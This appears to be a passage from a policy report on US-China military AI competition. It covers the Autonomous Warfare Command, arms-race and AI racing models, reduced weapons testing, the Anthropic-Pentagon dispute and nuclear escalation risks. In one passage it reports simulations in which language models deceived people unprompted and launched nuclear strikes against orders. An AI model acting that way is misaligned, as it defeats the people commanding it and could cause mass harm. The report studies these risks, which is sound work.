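Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wants to put the military's scattered drone work under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September 2026. An internal memo of 30 November calls for the Pentagon to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin operating by 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The president can create the command without Congress. But the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and its planned powers to budget and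 buy for itself may need a new law, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Support in Congress looked tenuous in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The memo's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate powers he already holds.

European governments are building similar systems on a smaller scale. Britain's defence review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, connecting sensors to weapons across its forces. Helsing, a German company that supplies attack drones to Ukraine, unveiled an uncrewed combat jet called the CA-1 Europa that September. Both American makers of jet drones have German partners and are offering to build their aircraft in Europe, according to FlightGlobal's *Anduril begins production of YFQ-44A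 autonomous fighter at new Ohio factory*. Europeans are arming mainly against Russia, and partly because they doubt that Trump would defend them, so most of Europe isn't racing China.

### Who reacted to whom?

The hardest part of Wallace's definition is the cause, because it depends on what each country would have done anyway.

The oldest example is the Third Offset, itself a response to growing Chinese and Russian forces. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the PLA, reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that Chinese officers followed American initiatives closely as they worked out their own ideas about AI. This is better evidence of attention than of reaction, because every competent army studies its rivals. AlphaGo's victory in 2016, which came between the Third Offset and China's 2017 AI plan, could explain the plan's timing just as well.

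After the Beijing parade of September 2025, Pentagon officials thought their combat drones lagged behind China's and pressed American companies to speed up. The next March, Anduril began building its Fury drone three months early. One defence official told The New York Times that this was part of an effort to close the gap with China.

Anduril announced the Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade, and already planned to start production in July 2026. The parade therefore brought the start forward by a few months at most, and the claim that it did so rests on a single unnamed official. Anduril also had a commercial reason to hurry, because it was still competing with General Atomics for the Air Force's production contract, and a working factory must have strengthened its bid.

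Replicator has the clearest link to China. According to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, a Congressional Research Service study presented it partly as a response to Chinese "military mass", meaning large numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The United States was therefore reacting to China, but not particularly to Chinese AI, and would have had the same reason to want cheap drones if the PLA had not adopted AI.

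The documented reactions are mostly American, which may only mean that American officials talk to reporters and Chinese officials don't.

### Ukraine, Ohio and ordinary modernisation

When Hegseth announced the new command, he said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Ukraine had few tanks and aircraft and turned to cheap drones, which now cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Any army that watched this would want drones, whoever its enemy was. Stone's *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (2026) attributes even the Fury's production to American interest in drones after Ukraine and Iran, and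 does not mention China.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition, because they show what works and spread it. It expresses confidence only in the direction of this effect and does not estimate its size. The effect would make it hard to tell what is driving a military buildup. If China and the United States both learn from the war in Ukraine, their drone fleets will grow at the same time and look like a race, even if neither is responding to the other. Each may then start responding to the other's new fleet.

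Domestic industry is another possible cause. Anduril promised about 4,000 jobs in return for $310 million in grants from Ohio's economic development agency and a state tax credit that could be worth more than $450 million, according to WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026). Together, the grants and tax credit could equal more than 80 per cent of the $910 million Anduril has committed. This support explains why the factory is in Ohio better than it explains why the Air Force wants the aircraft. Still, a factory with thousands of workers gives politicians a reason to keep buying drones even if China stops.

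Some military AI development is ordinary modernisation. Jack Shanahan, the general who helped create Project Maven, told The New York Times that the military had more data than it could make sense of without AI. The military would have had this problem even without a Chinese rival.

One way to sort these explanations is by where a weapon would be useful. A small attack drone costing $2,300 suits trench warfare like Ukraine's. It could help Taiwanese soldiers on a beach, but few drones that cheap could cross the Taiwan Strait. A jet that flies with fighters and carries air-to-air missiles makes far more sense against China. On this evidence, China is a major reason for the Fury and Replicator, and a minor one for Maven and the cheapest drones. This differs greatly from Wallace's picture of two countries that drive each other's spending.

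### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, worked out what reaction would do to two countries' arsenals over time. PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson* summarises his model as a balance between threat and burden. Each country arms in response to the other's weapons, and the cost of its own weapons holds it back. Richardson added a constant for grievances and ambitions, which make a country arm even if its rival has nothing. For country A, and in the same way for country B:

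yearly change in A's stock = (reaction × B's stock) − (cost × A's stock) + grievance

Suppose that each country starts with 10,000 drones and that grievance adds 10,000 a year. Cost is 0.4, meaning that upkeep, losses and tight budgets remove four-tenths of each country's stock every year. If reaction is 0.2, each country adds one drone a year for every five its rival has. In the first year, each country gains 2,000 drones from reaction and 10,000 from grievance but loses 4,000 to cost, so it ends with 18,000. If reaction is 0.5, it ends with 21,000, and the gap of 3,000 between the two cases widens each year.

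| Year | Drones per country, reaction 0.2 | Drones per country, reaction 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 18,000 | 21,000 |
| 5 | 37,000 | 77,000 |
| 10 | 46,000 | 185,000 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 640,000 |

With the weaker reaction, the build-up slows and settles at 50,000 drones each, where reaction and grievance add 20,000 a year and cost removes the same number. With the stronger reaction, every extra drone provokes more building than its cost prevents, so the numbers grow without limit.

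When the two countries differ, the build-up settles if the product of their cost numbers is larger than the product of their reaction numbers. Suppose A reacts strongly, at 0.6, and B weakly, at 0.2, with both costs still at 0.4. The reactions multiply to 0.12 and the costs to 0.16, so the build-up settles at 250,000 drones for A and 150,000 for B. One country's weak reaction can therefore keep the build-up from growing without limit, though in this example that country ends up with the smaller force.

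Falling prices have the opposite effect. A drone that costs half as much is less of a burden, which lowers the cost number, and if that number fell below 0.2, even the weaker reaction in the table would produce a runaway. But cheap drones also go out of date quickly, which raises the cost number again, so the net effect isn't obvious.

The model also shows that rising totals are weak evidence of an arms race. If reaction is zero, so that neither country reacts to the other, and grievance grows by 4,000 drones a year as each learns more from Ukraine, each country has about 41,000 drones after four years. With a reaction of 0.2 and a constant grievance, each would have only 34,000, so someone who saw only the totals might well mistake the first case for the arms race.

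PRIO cites evidence that models like Richardson's describe the military spending of India and Pakistan well. The two countries are neighbours with long-running budgets and mostly conventional weapons, so it is not clear that the models would also work for software.

### Counting software

Richardson assumed that each country knows what the other has. In practice, each reacts to an estimate, and an overestimate has the same effect as a stronger reaction. If both countries in the example react at 0.2 but believe the other has three times as many drones as it really does, they behave as though they reacted at 0.6. A build-up that would have settled at 50,000 then grows without limit.

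AI makes such mistakes likely, because satellite images can show how many destroyers are in a shipyard but not how many drones carry software for recognising destroyers. Much of the spending on AI is also private. Scharre left private spending out because most of it has nothing to do with weapons, and got a very small figure. Including it would give a very large figure that is a poor measure of spending on arms. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that, with so many statistics and so little agreement on which ones matter, a careful selection can support any story.

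Kot argues that the difficulty of telling civilian from military work depends on the country as well as the technology. It is harder for foreigners where companies must obey the state, and where civilian and military industry share factories and staff. From the 1990s the United States tried to approve sales to Chinese civilian users and refuse those that would directly help the PLA. As military-civil fusion blurred that line, Washington moved towards restricting sales of advanced chips to China as a whole. Kot relies on a single case and warns against treating America as a pure market economy and China as its opposite.

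Beijing has much the same problem. Advisor Perspectives reports that SpaceX, xAI and OpenAI took part in successful bids in a prize competition that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit helped to launch. A Chinese analyst estimating American military AI would have to decide how much of those companies' work to count. A cautious analyst would probably count too much, as would a cautious American assessing Zhipu.

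### Better data

The most useful evidence would be yearly figures for both countries, using one definition and starting before the Third Offset. Even the American figures would take work to compile, because the Pentagon failed its ninth audit in 2026 and some of DAWG's growth comes from programmes that other offices used to run. For China, CSET could recount its 2020 contracts using its newer definition, which would at least give a trend for public purchases.

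To find the cause, researchers need to know what each country planned before its rival acted, besides the figures themselves. Pentagon budgets usually include forecasts for later years, so researchers could compare the drones planned before the September 2025 parade with those the Pentagon later bought. The difference would be an upper limit on its reaction to the parade, since Ukraine and Iran would account for some of it. The PLA publishes no such forecasts, so historians may have to wait for its archives.

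A budget decision in Congress may test whether the PLA's drone orders respond to American plans. If Congress refuses the $53.6 billion that the White House wanted for drones through reconciliation, those plans will shrink suddenly for reasons unrelated to China. PLA orders should then slow over the next few years if the PLA is reacting to the United States, while continued growth at the same rate would mean that something else is driving them.

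## Does the competition make AI less safe?

A country in a hurry can spend more or skip some of the work. Testing is easy to skip because an untested weapon looks just like one that has passed its tests. An official who believes a rival is close behind may be tempted to skip tests even if the two countries are not in an arms race by Wallace's definition. Competition could therefore be making today's weapons and chatbots less safe, though opponents of racing worry most about losing control of a future superintelligence.

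### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how a race could reduce safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

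A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e measures how much the team minds a rival winning, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know how able the other is, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, so winning would be worth about s − d to it. Standing aside would be worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e. The follower has no reason to overtake unless s − d is larger than s(1 − e). The two are equal when se = d, so the most safety the leader can afford is

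s = d/e

or complete safety if d is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader can raise safety only to s = 0.2 without losing the race, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If e is only 0.4, the leader can raise s to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. If the leader then chose s = 0.6, it would lose the race, because the follower would get 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.36 from standing aside.

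Doubling the lead to 0.4 also cuts the chance of disaster, from 80 per cent to 60 per cent when e = 1 and from 50 per cent to zero when e = 0.4. People who want a large American lead can therefore cite this model as easily as people who want less hostility.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's abilities. Suppose there are two teams, each of which considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, and differences in ability can matter as much as precautions. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and 67 per cent if both know everything. More competitors also increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, and none knowing anyone's ability, the chance rises from 50 per cent to 80.

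Inspection helped in the earlier drone example, where each state was unsure whether the other was holding back. Here, the teams are instead unsure how capable they are. Two governments might therefore benefit from showing each other their precautions but be harmed by revealing their progress.

Nobody has measured d or e for China and the United States, so the model's percentages don't measure the real risk. The model also assumes that every precaution slows development, although a test that finds a fault early can save time. And it leaves out anyone who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, whose e would be above 1. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials could come to think this way about AI, as some people did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red".

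### When a weapon fails

In the model, a disaster hurts careful and careless teams equally. But much of the harm from a faulty weapon falls on the army that fields it, and its enemy may benefit.

A small change to the model, which Armstrong and colleagues did not consider, shows how much this could matter. Suppose the follower values a failure of the leader's weapon at 1, as much as a success of its own. Standing aside is then worth s(1 − e) + (1 − s), or 1 − se, and the follower overtakes only if s is above (1 + d)/(1 + e). With a lead of 0.2, the leader can now choose s = 0.6 without being overtaken when e = 1, and about 0.86 when e = 0.4. The chance of failure falls from 80 per cent to 40 in the first case and from 50 to 14 in the second.

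So commanders have a good reason to test autonomous weapons. The officials running Project Agincourt, Hegseth's effort to speed up the weapons' adoption, wrote in October 2026 that the Pentagon would decide which systems to buy in quantity based on exercises and combat. They also wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

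The reason is weaker when someone else suffers the consequences. The people killed at Minab were Iranian civilians, and a supplier or official who meets a deadline may have moved to other work before a fault appears. A fault that shows up only in a large war could also go unnoticed for decades.

Armies don't always act on what their tests find, either. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March one battery's software misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the crew fired. On 2 April another battery's system wrongly displayed a ballistic missile, and the battery fired and hit a US Navy F/A-18.

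The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. Exercises had already shown that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft worked poorly, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Iraq was not a technological rival, so an arms race can't explain the neglect.

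Too little trust in computers can be just as deadly. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

In a 1999 experiment on over-trust in automation, Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Students with an automated aid that was usually right noticed only 59 per cent of the events it missed, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a machine or a person. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-trust it, and greater knowledge reduced the problem. Neither experiment tested soldiers in combat.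 But if knowledge also helps soldiers, an army that rushes AI to its units before training them risks having them trust it too much.

Testing is also much harder for language models than for radars. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that current methods can't guarantee that the most advanced models will be safe in military use. They cite simulations with 12 models from 2024 and early 2025, in which models deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against orders. Companies have since replaced those models, and models may not behave in real use as they do in simulations. Still, there is no agreed way to test newer models thoroughly.

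### Fewer testers at the Pentagon

The Pentagon has an office that checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). It oversaw 173 weapons programmes, so the order would have raised the number of programmes per person from about two to almost four.

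The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The testing office's remaining staff told GAO they had too many programmes, including some in fields they did not know. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, and worried that the services would use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. The layoffs stopped in November 2025 and the office has since regained some of its staff, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

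This was a real cut in safety work, but there is little sign that China caused it. Hegseth said he was removing "redundant, non-essential" functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and expected to save $300 million a year. The cut applied to all kinds of weapons, with or without AI. Former defence officials interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* agreed that it could get weapons into service faster, but feared the loss of an independent check.

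The testing office might well have lost staff even if China had no AI programme, because the administration was shrinking much of the government at the time. Rendall and colleagues note that the administration's efficiency drive in early 2025 targeted all recently hired federal employees, including most of those working on AI.

Hegseth cited competition when he launched the Pentagon's AI strategy in January 2026, calling military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" in a speech at SpaceX. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), he said that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its operators intend. The strategy set a goal of putting new commercial models into military use within 30 days of their release. That leaves little time to test a model when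 its maker may still be finding faults in it.

The strategy's effects are harder to identify. In October 2026 the GAO reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The division that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. But most of the projects had taken at least some first steps, and a few were at an early stage. The GAO has no similar survey from before the strategy, so these problems could predate it.

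Some of the new rules are stricter. Since September 2026, a person has had to review any AI-generated change to software that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Other rules remove steps that may have had little value. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order on defences against drones that stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless something important has changed. The order also tells commanders to count delay as a risk, which seems reasonable when troops are under drone attack and could die during the delay.

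### The rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomy and sets rules for approving autonomous weapons. Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in 2023. Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before troops can use them, but the deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need", as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. The testing office is part of the group that supports the review, so its loss of staff could weaken this check too. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

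In June 2026, Trump ordered an update to the directive through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gives mixed instructions. He blames "undue bureaucracy" for slowing the adoption of AI and wants to remove unnecessary barriers. He complains that competitors use military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", though he doesn't name China. But he also requires thorough testing, and AI that people can monitor and correct. The Pentagon could use the memorandum to justify either a looser or a stricter directive.

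The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so they may learn of one before the public does.

In a letter to Hegseth, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former marine, warned that rushing the revision to meet the short deadline could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He also wrote that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting people in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. Much of the harm would fall on the United States itself, and it could be especially serious in a war over Taiwan, where American forces would depend on bases in Japan.

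The Pentagon's targeting manual, in a revision approved in April 2026, presents competition as a reason to give up human control in the future. It says that the speed of war and "our adversaries' own advances in AI" may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The manual doesn't show that the Pentagon has already given up human control, and a Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

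### The dispute with Anthropic

Under the January strategy, officials also had to require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic, whose Claude model was used in Maven, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and offered to help the Pentagon improve them. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, but that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits.

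Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, and it refused. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that a foreign enemy could exploit. Anthropic went to court. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

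The June memorandum applied the Pentagon's position much more widely. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. A law firm's analysis, Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), takes this to cover companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

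Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said during the dispute that the United States had to prepare for what China was doing. But the dispute could have happened without China. No army wants a supplier to be able to restrict its software during a war, and the war on Iran began the day after Hegseth's deadline.

Competition between American companies had a clearer effect, because the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms when other companies wanted the work. But even without a supplier's ban, a fully autonomous weapon built on another company's model would have to pass the review under Directive 3000.09, unless the deputy secretary waived it.

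### Testing in the PLA

The PLA has its own testing rules. A regulation that took effect in February 2022 requires new equipment to be tested in conditions close to combat, and Xi repeated that demand in July 2026. But China has published nothing like Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't tell who has to approve an autonomous weapon or what could stop it.

The short deadlines in many PLA tenders are fairly normal for prototypes. Safety depends on how much testing a prototype then gets before a unit relies on it.

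Chinese specialists write openly about weak testing and unreliable software, as Bresnick's 2024 study and the artillery academy's warning about DeepSeek showed. The Chinese army lets its academics publish such criticism, so it is at least aware of the problem, but the articles don't show whether anyone fixed it.

No public document shows that the PLA dropped a safety test to keep up with the United States. This is weak evidence of caution, since the PLA would be unlikely to publish an order to skip a test. Cuts to American testing are easier to find because Congress has auditors who look for them. Where Chinese testing is poor, corruption could explain it just as well as rivalry could. The PLA also has a reason to be careful even when it is in a hurry, because the Party fears weapons that don't follow orders.

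### Chatbots and other civilian AI

OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, when it had few close competitors. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, and that people familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests. The racing model predicts this kind of change when a lead shrinks, although better tools could explain part of it.

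Most of OpenAI's close rivals were American, but a Chinese company also affected its plans. When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, though he did not say that it would test them less.

Companies have also weakened their safety commitments. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and its executives said that pausing alone made little sense while competitors carried on. These are the best-documented cases of competition reducing safety commitments, because the companies themselves gave competition as the reason. But they were referring to competitors in general, most of which are in California rather than China.

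China comes up much more often when companies and politicians discuss regulation. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A month later, Trump and Mike Johnson cited the race with China when they argued against slowing down or regulating quickly.

Several decisions that fit this argument had other causes. In January 2025 Trump revoked a Biden order that had made developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results with the government. He said he was removing barriers to American leadership in AI. But Republicans had already promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, partly because it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", so he would probably have revoked it anyway. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 after opponents warned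 that it would help China. But in his veto message he objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how dangerous their uses were.

The Trump administration has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing. The administration seems to use the race argument selectively, since it gives up safety rules to stay ahead of China but then lets China buy better chips.

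Chinese regulators have loosened rules too. In April 2023 they proposed requiring companies that offered chatbots to guarantee that their training data was accurate. By July they had softened this to a duty to improve the data, and had exempted systems not offered to the public. They wanted the domestic industry to grow, and catching up with America was probably one of several reasons.

Supporters of an American lead reply that this is a reason for a bigger lead, which would give American companies time to be careful. OpenAI, for example, used its lead this way with GPT-4. But in the racing model, the level of safety depends on the distance to the nearest competitor, and a leading American company's nearest competitor is usually another American company.

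Suppose such a company is 0.2 ahead of the best Chinese one but only 0.05 ahead of an American one, and minds losing to either equally (e = 0.4). Competition from the American company then lowers its safety level from 0.5 to 0.125 and raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 87.5 per cent. It could use its lead over China to be safer only if all the American companies slowed down together, or if they hardly minded losing to each other. Amodei's plan would use the lead this way, but Trump has refused to slow down.

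### How to find the cause

Comparing weapons programmes would help separate the effect of China from a general wish for speed. If China is the reason for less testing, the Pentagon should have cut testing more for programmes meant for a war in the Pacific than for others. Suppose the average test period fell from 12 months to 8 for the Pacific programmes and from 12 months to 9 for the rest. Only one of the four months lost would then be due to China, and the Pentagon would probably have cut the other three anyway. Researchers would also need to check whether the Pacific programmes were simpler to test, which could explain the extra month.

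Congress could ask how often the deputy secretary has waived the review of autonomous weapons, and what "urgent military need" justified each waiver. A waiver that cited a particular Chinese weapon would be much better evidence than a speech about an AI race. For civilian AI, companies could publish how long they tested each model and when they set its release date. If they tested for less time after Chinese releases but not after American ones, competition from China would be the likely cause.

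Shorter testing doesn't always make a product less safe, so researchers would need accident figures as well. The US Air Force already reports serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours and could do the same for its autonomous jets. It would also have to count near misses and wrongly identified targets, because a drone can fly normally and still attack the wrong building.

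## Could the competition lead to war?

China and the United States could go to war over Taiwan even without AI, so the question is how much military AI raises or lowers that risk. Some analysts fear that AI could expose hidden nuclear missiles, leave leaders less time to decide, let machines shoot at each other before people can intervene, or convince one government that it is about to fall permanently behind. Others expect AI to make war less likely, because a country can lose a drone without losing a pilot and better software might catch false alarms.

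### Hidden missiles

China keeps its nuclear missiles in silos, on trucks and on submarines. Satellites can photograph a silo, so an enemy knows where to aim. Trucks and submarines are safer because they move, and a truck can wait in a tunnel. To destroy a truck, American forces would have to spot it coming out, tell it from a decoy, follow it and hit it before it hid again. AI could speed up each step by comparing satellite images, radar and intercepted radio signals as they arrive. Missile defences would then have to stop only the few surviving missiles that China launched.

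Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese military and civilian studies and published his findings on 23 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports that the researchers worry AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that Beijing fears a quick attack on any weapon that leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese report on the review. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that China has about 620 warheads. The United States has about 3,700 and deploys roughly 1,800 of them, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*.

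The review is evidence of Chinese fears about American AI. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the review doesn't show AI can already locate Chinese missiles and includes no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers in any country also have reason to emphasise threats.

But fear alone can change what a country builds. Xi began enlarging the nuclear arsenal about ten years ago so that enough missiles would survive a first strike. China has since built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now fields more nuclear weapons, of more types, than ever before. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. American concern about China's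 build-up was one obstacle to extending it, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Buckley's review suggests that fear of American AI could make China less willing to limit its arsenal. AI is only one cause of all this, since China began building the silo fields before ChatGPT existed.

Even with the help of AI, an American strike to disarm China would be a reckless gamble unless it was almost certain to destroy each mobile missile. Suppose China had 100 of these missiles and the United States had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, ten would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be about one in 38,000. That chance would rise to 37 per cent if the odds for each missile were 99 per cent, and to 90 per cent if they were 99.9 per cent. The calculation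 would change if one attack could disable many missiles together, for instance by cutting the communications that carry the order to launch.

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains why he doubts that even superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. A disarming strike would need thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work correctly at once, and nobody could rehearse it. The target country could add decoys, move its launchers at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and print its launch codes on paper. If AI ever made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, deep in its interior, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

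This is a strong argument that an American president would not coolly plan such a strike. Fearon is less reassuring about a crisis, when each government might fear that the other was about to fire. He also accepts that countermeasures can create new dangers. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is working towards "early warning counterstrike", or launching missiles before incoming warheads land. That would protect missiles in silos, but only if China's leaders could decide within minutes.

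### Less time to decide

The best-known figure in Buckley's review comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, who wrote that AI and other technologies could let the United States cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". The scenario is hypothetical and doesn't establish that American forces can do this or want to.

Even if the estimate is right, speed could have two effects. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from China to the United States, and AI doesn't change that. If software cut the analysis of a warning from ten minutes to one, the president would have nine more minutes to think. But Chinese planners also have to consider an American first strike, where a faster American decision could put a missile in the air before a truck carrying a Chinese missile gets back to its tunnel.

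Both countries say that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told Buckley that nobody is handing that decision to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information the decision depends on. Clubic reports that two PLA institutes also warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command.

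False information has nearly caused disaster without AI. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm. Software that also checked radar data might have caught the mistake sooner, but it might also have given Petrov a confident summary that he could not easily question.

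Cyberattacks could be harder to judge than missile attacks. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the targeted government might have minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, President Kennedy had days to decide. Most of his advisers favoured an air strike at first, but after long discussion he chose a naval blockade. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the superpowers kept their Cold War crises from becoming wars partly because leaders had hours to decide and could talk to each other, and that AI puts both at risk. A weaker state might even automate its response for fear that its leaders would be killed before they could give an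 order. Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was built to make retaliation possible even if that happened.

### A drone encounter in the Taiwan Strait

The following encounter is invented. An American patrol aircraft with a crew of nine is flying through the strait with two armed jet drones. A Chinese surveillance drone is following it with two armed escorts. Both governments have let their drones defend themselves and nearby aircraft without waiting for an operator. The US Air Force says it doesn't currently allow this.

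| Time | What happens | The rule behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | A navigation error takes a Chinese escort within 5 km of the patrol aircraft | None |
| 2 seconds | An American drone turns towards the escort and switches on its targeting radar | Protect the crew from anything that comes within 5 km |
| 4 seconds | The Chinese escorts jam the radar and also cut the American drones off from their operators | Jam any targeting radar |
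| 7 seconds | The American drone fires | Treat jamming near a crewed aircraft as an attack |
| 15 seconds | The missile destroys one escort, and the other fires back | Return fire |
| 30 seconds | Operators on both sides begin to understand what has happened | None |

Each of these rules is defensive, and an engineer could test each one separately without seeing the danger. The danger appears only when the two countries' software interacts, and neither country would show the other its rules beforehand. Afterward, no one could tell from the logs who started the clash, because the American log would show the Chinese escort moving first, while the Chinese log would show the incident starting with an American targeting radar.

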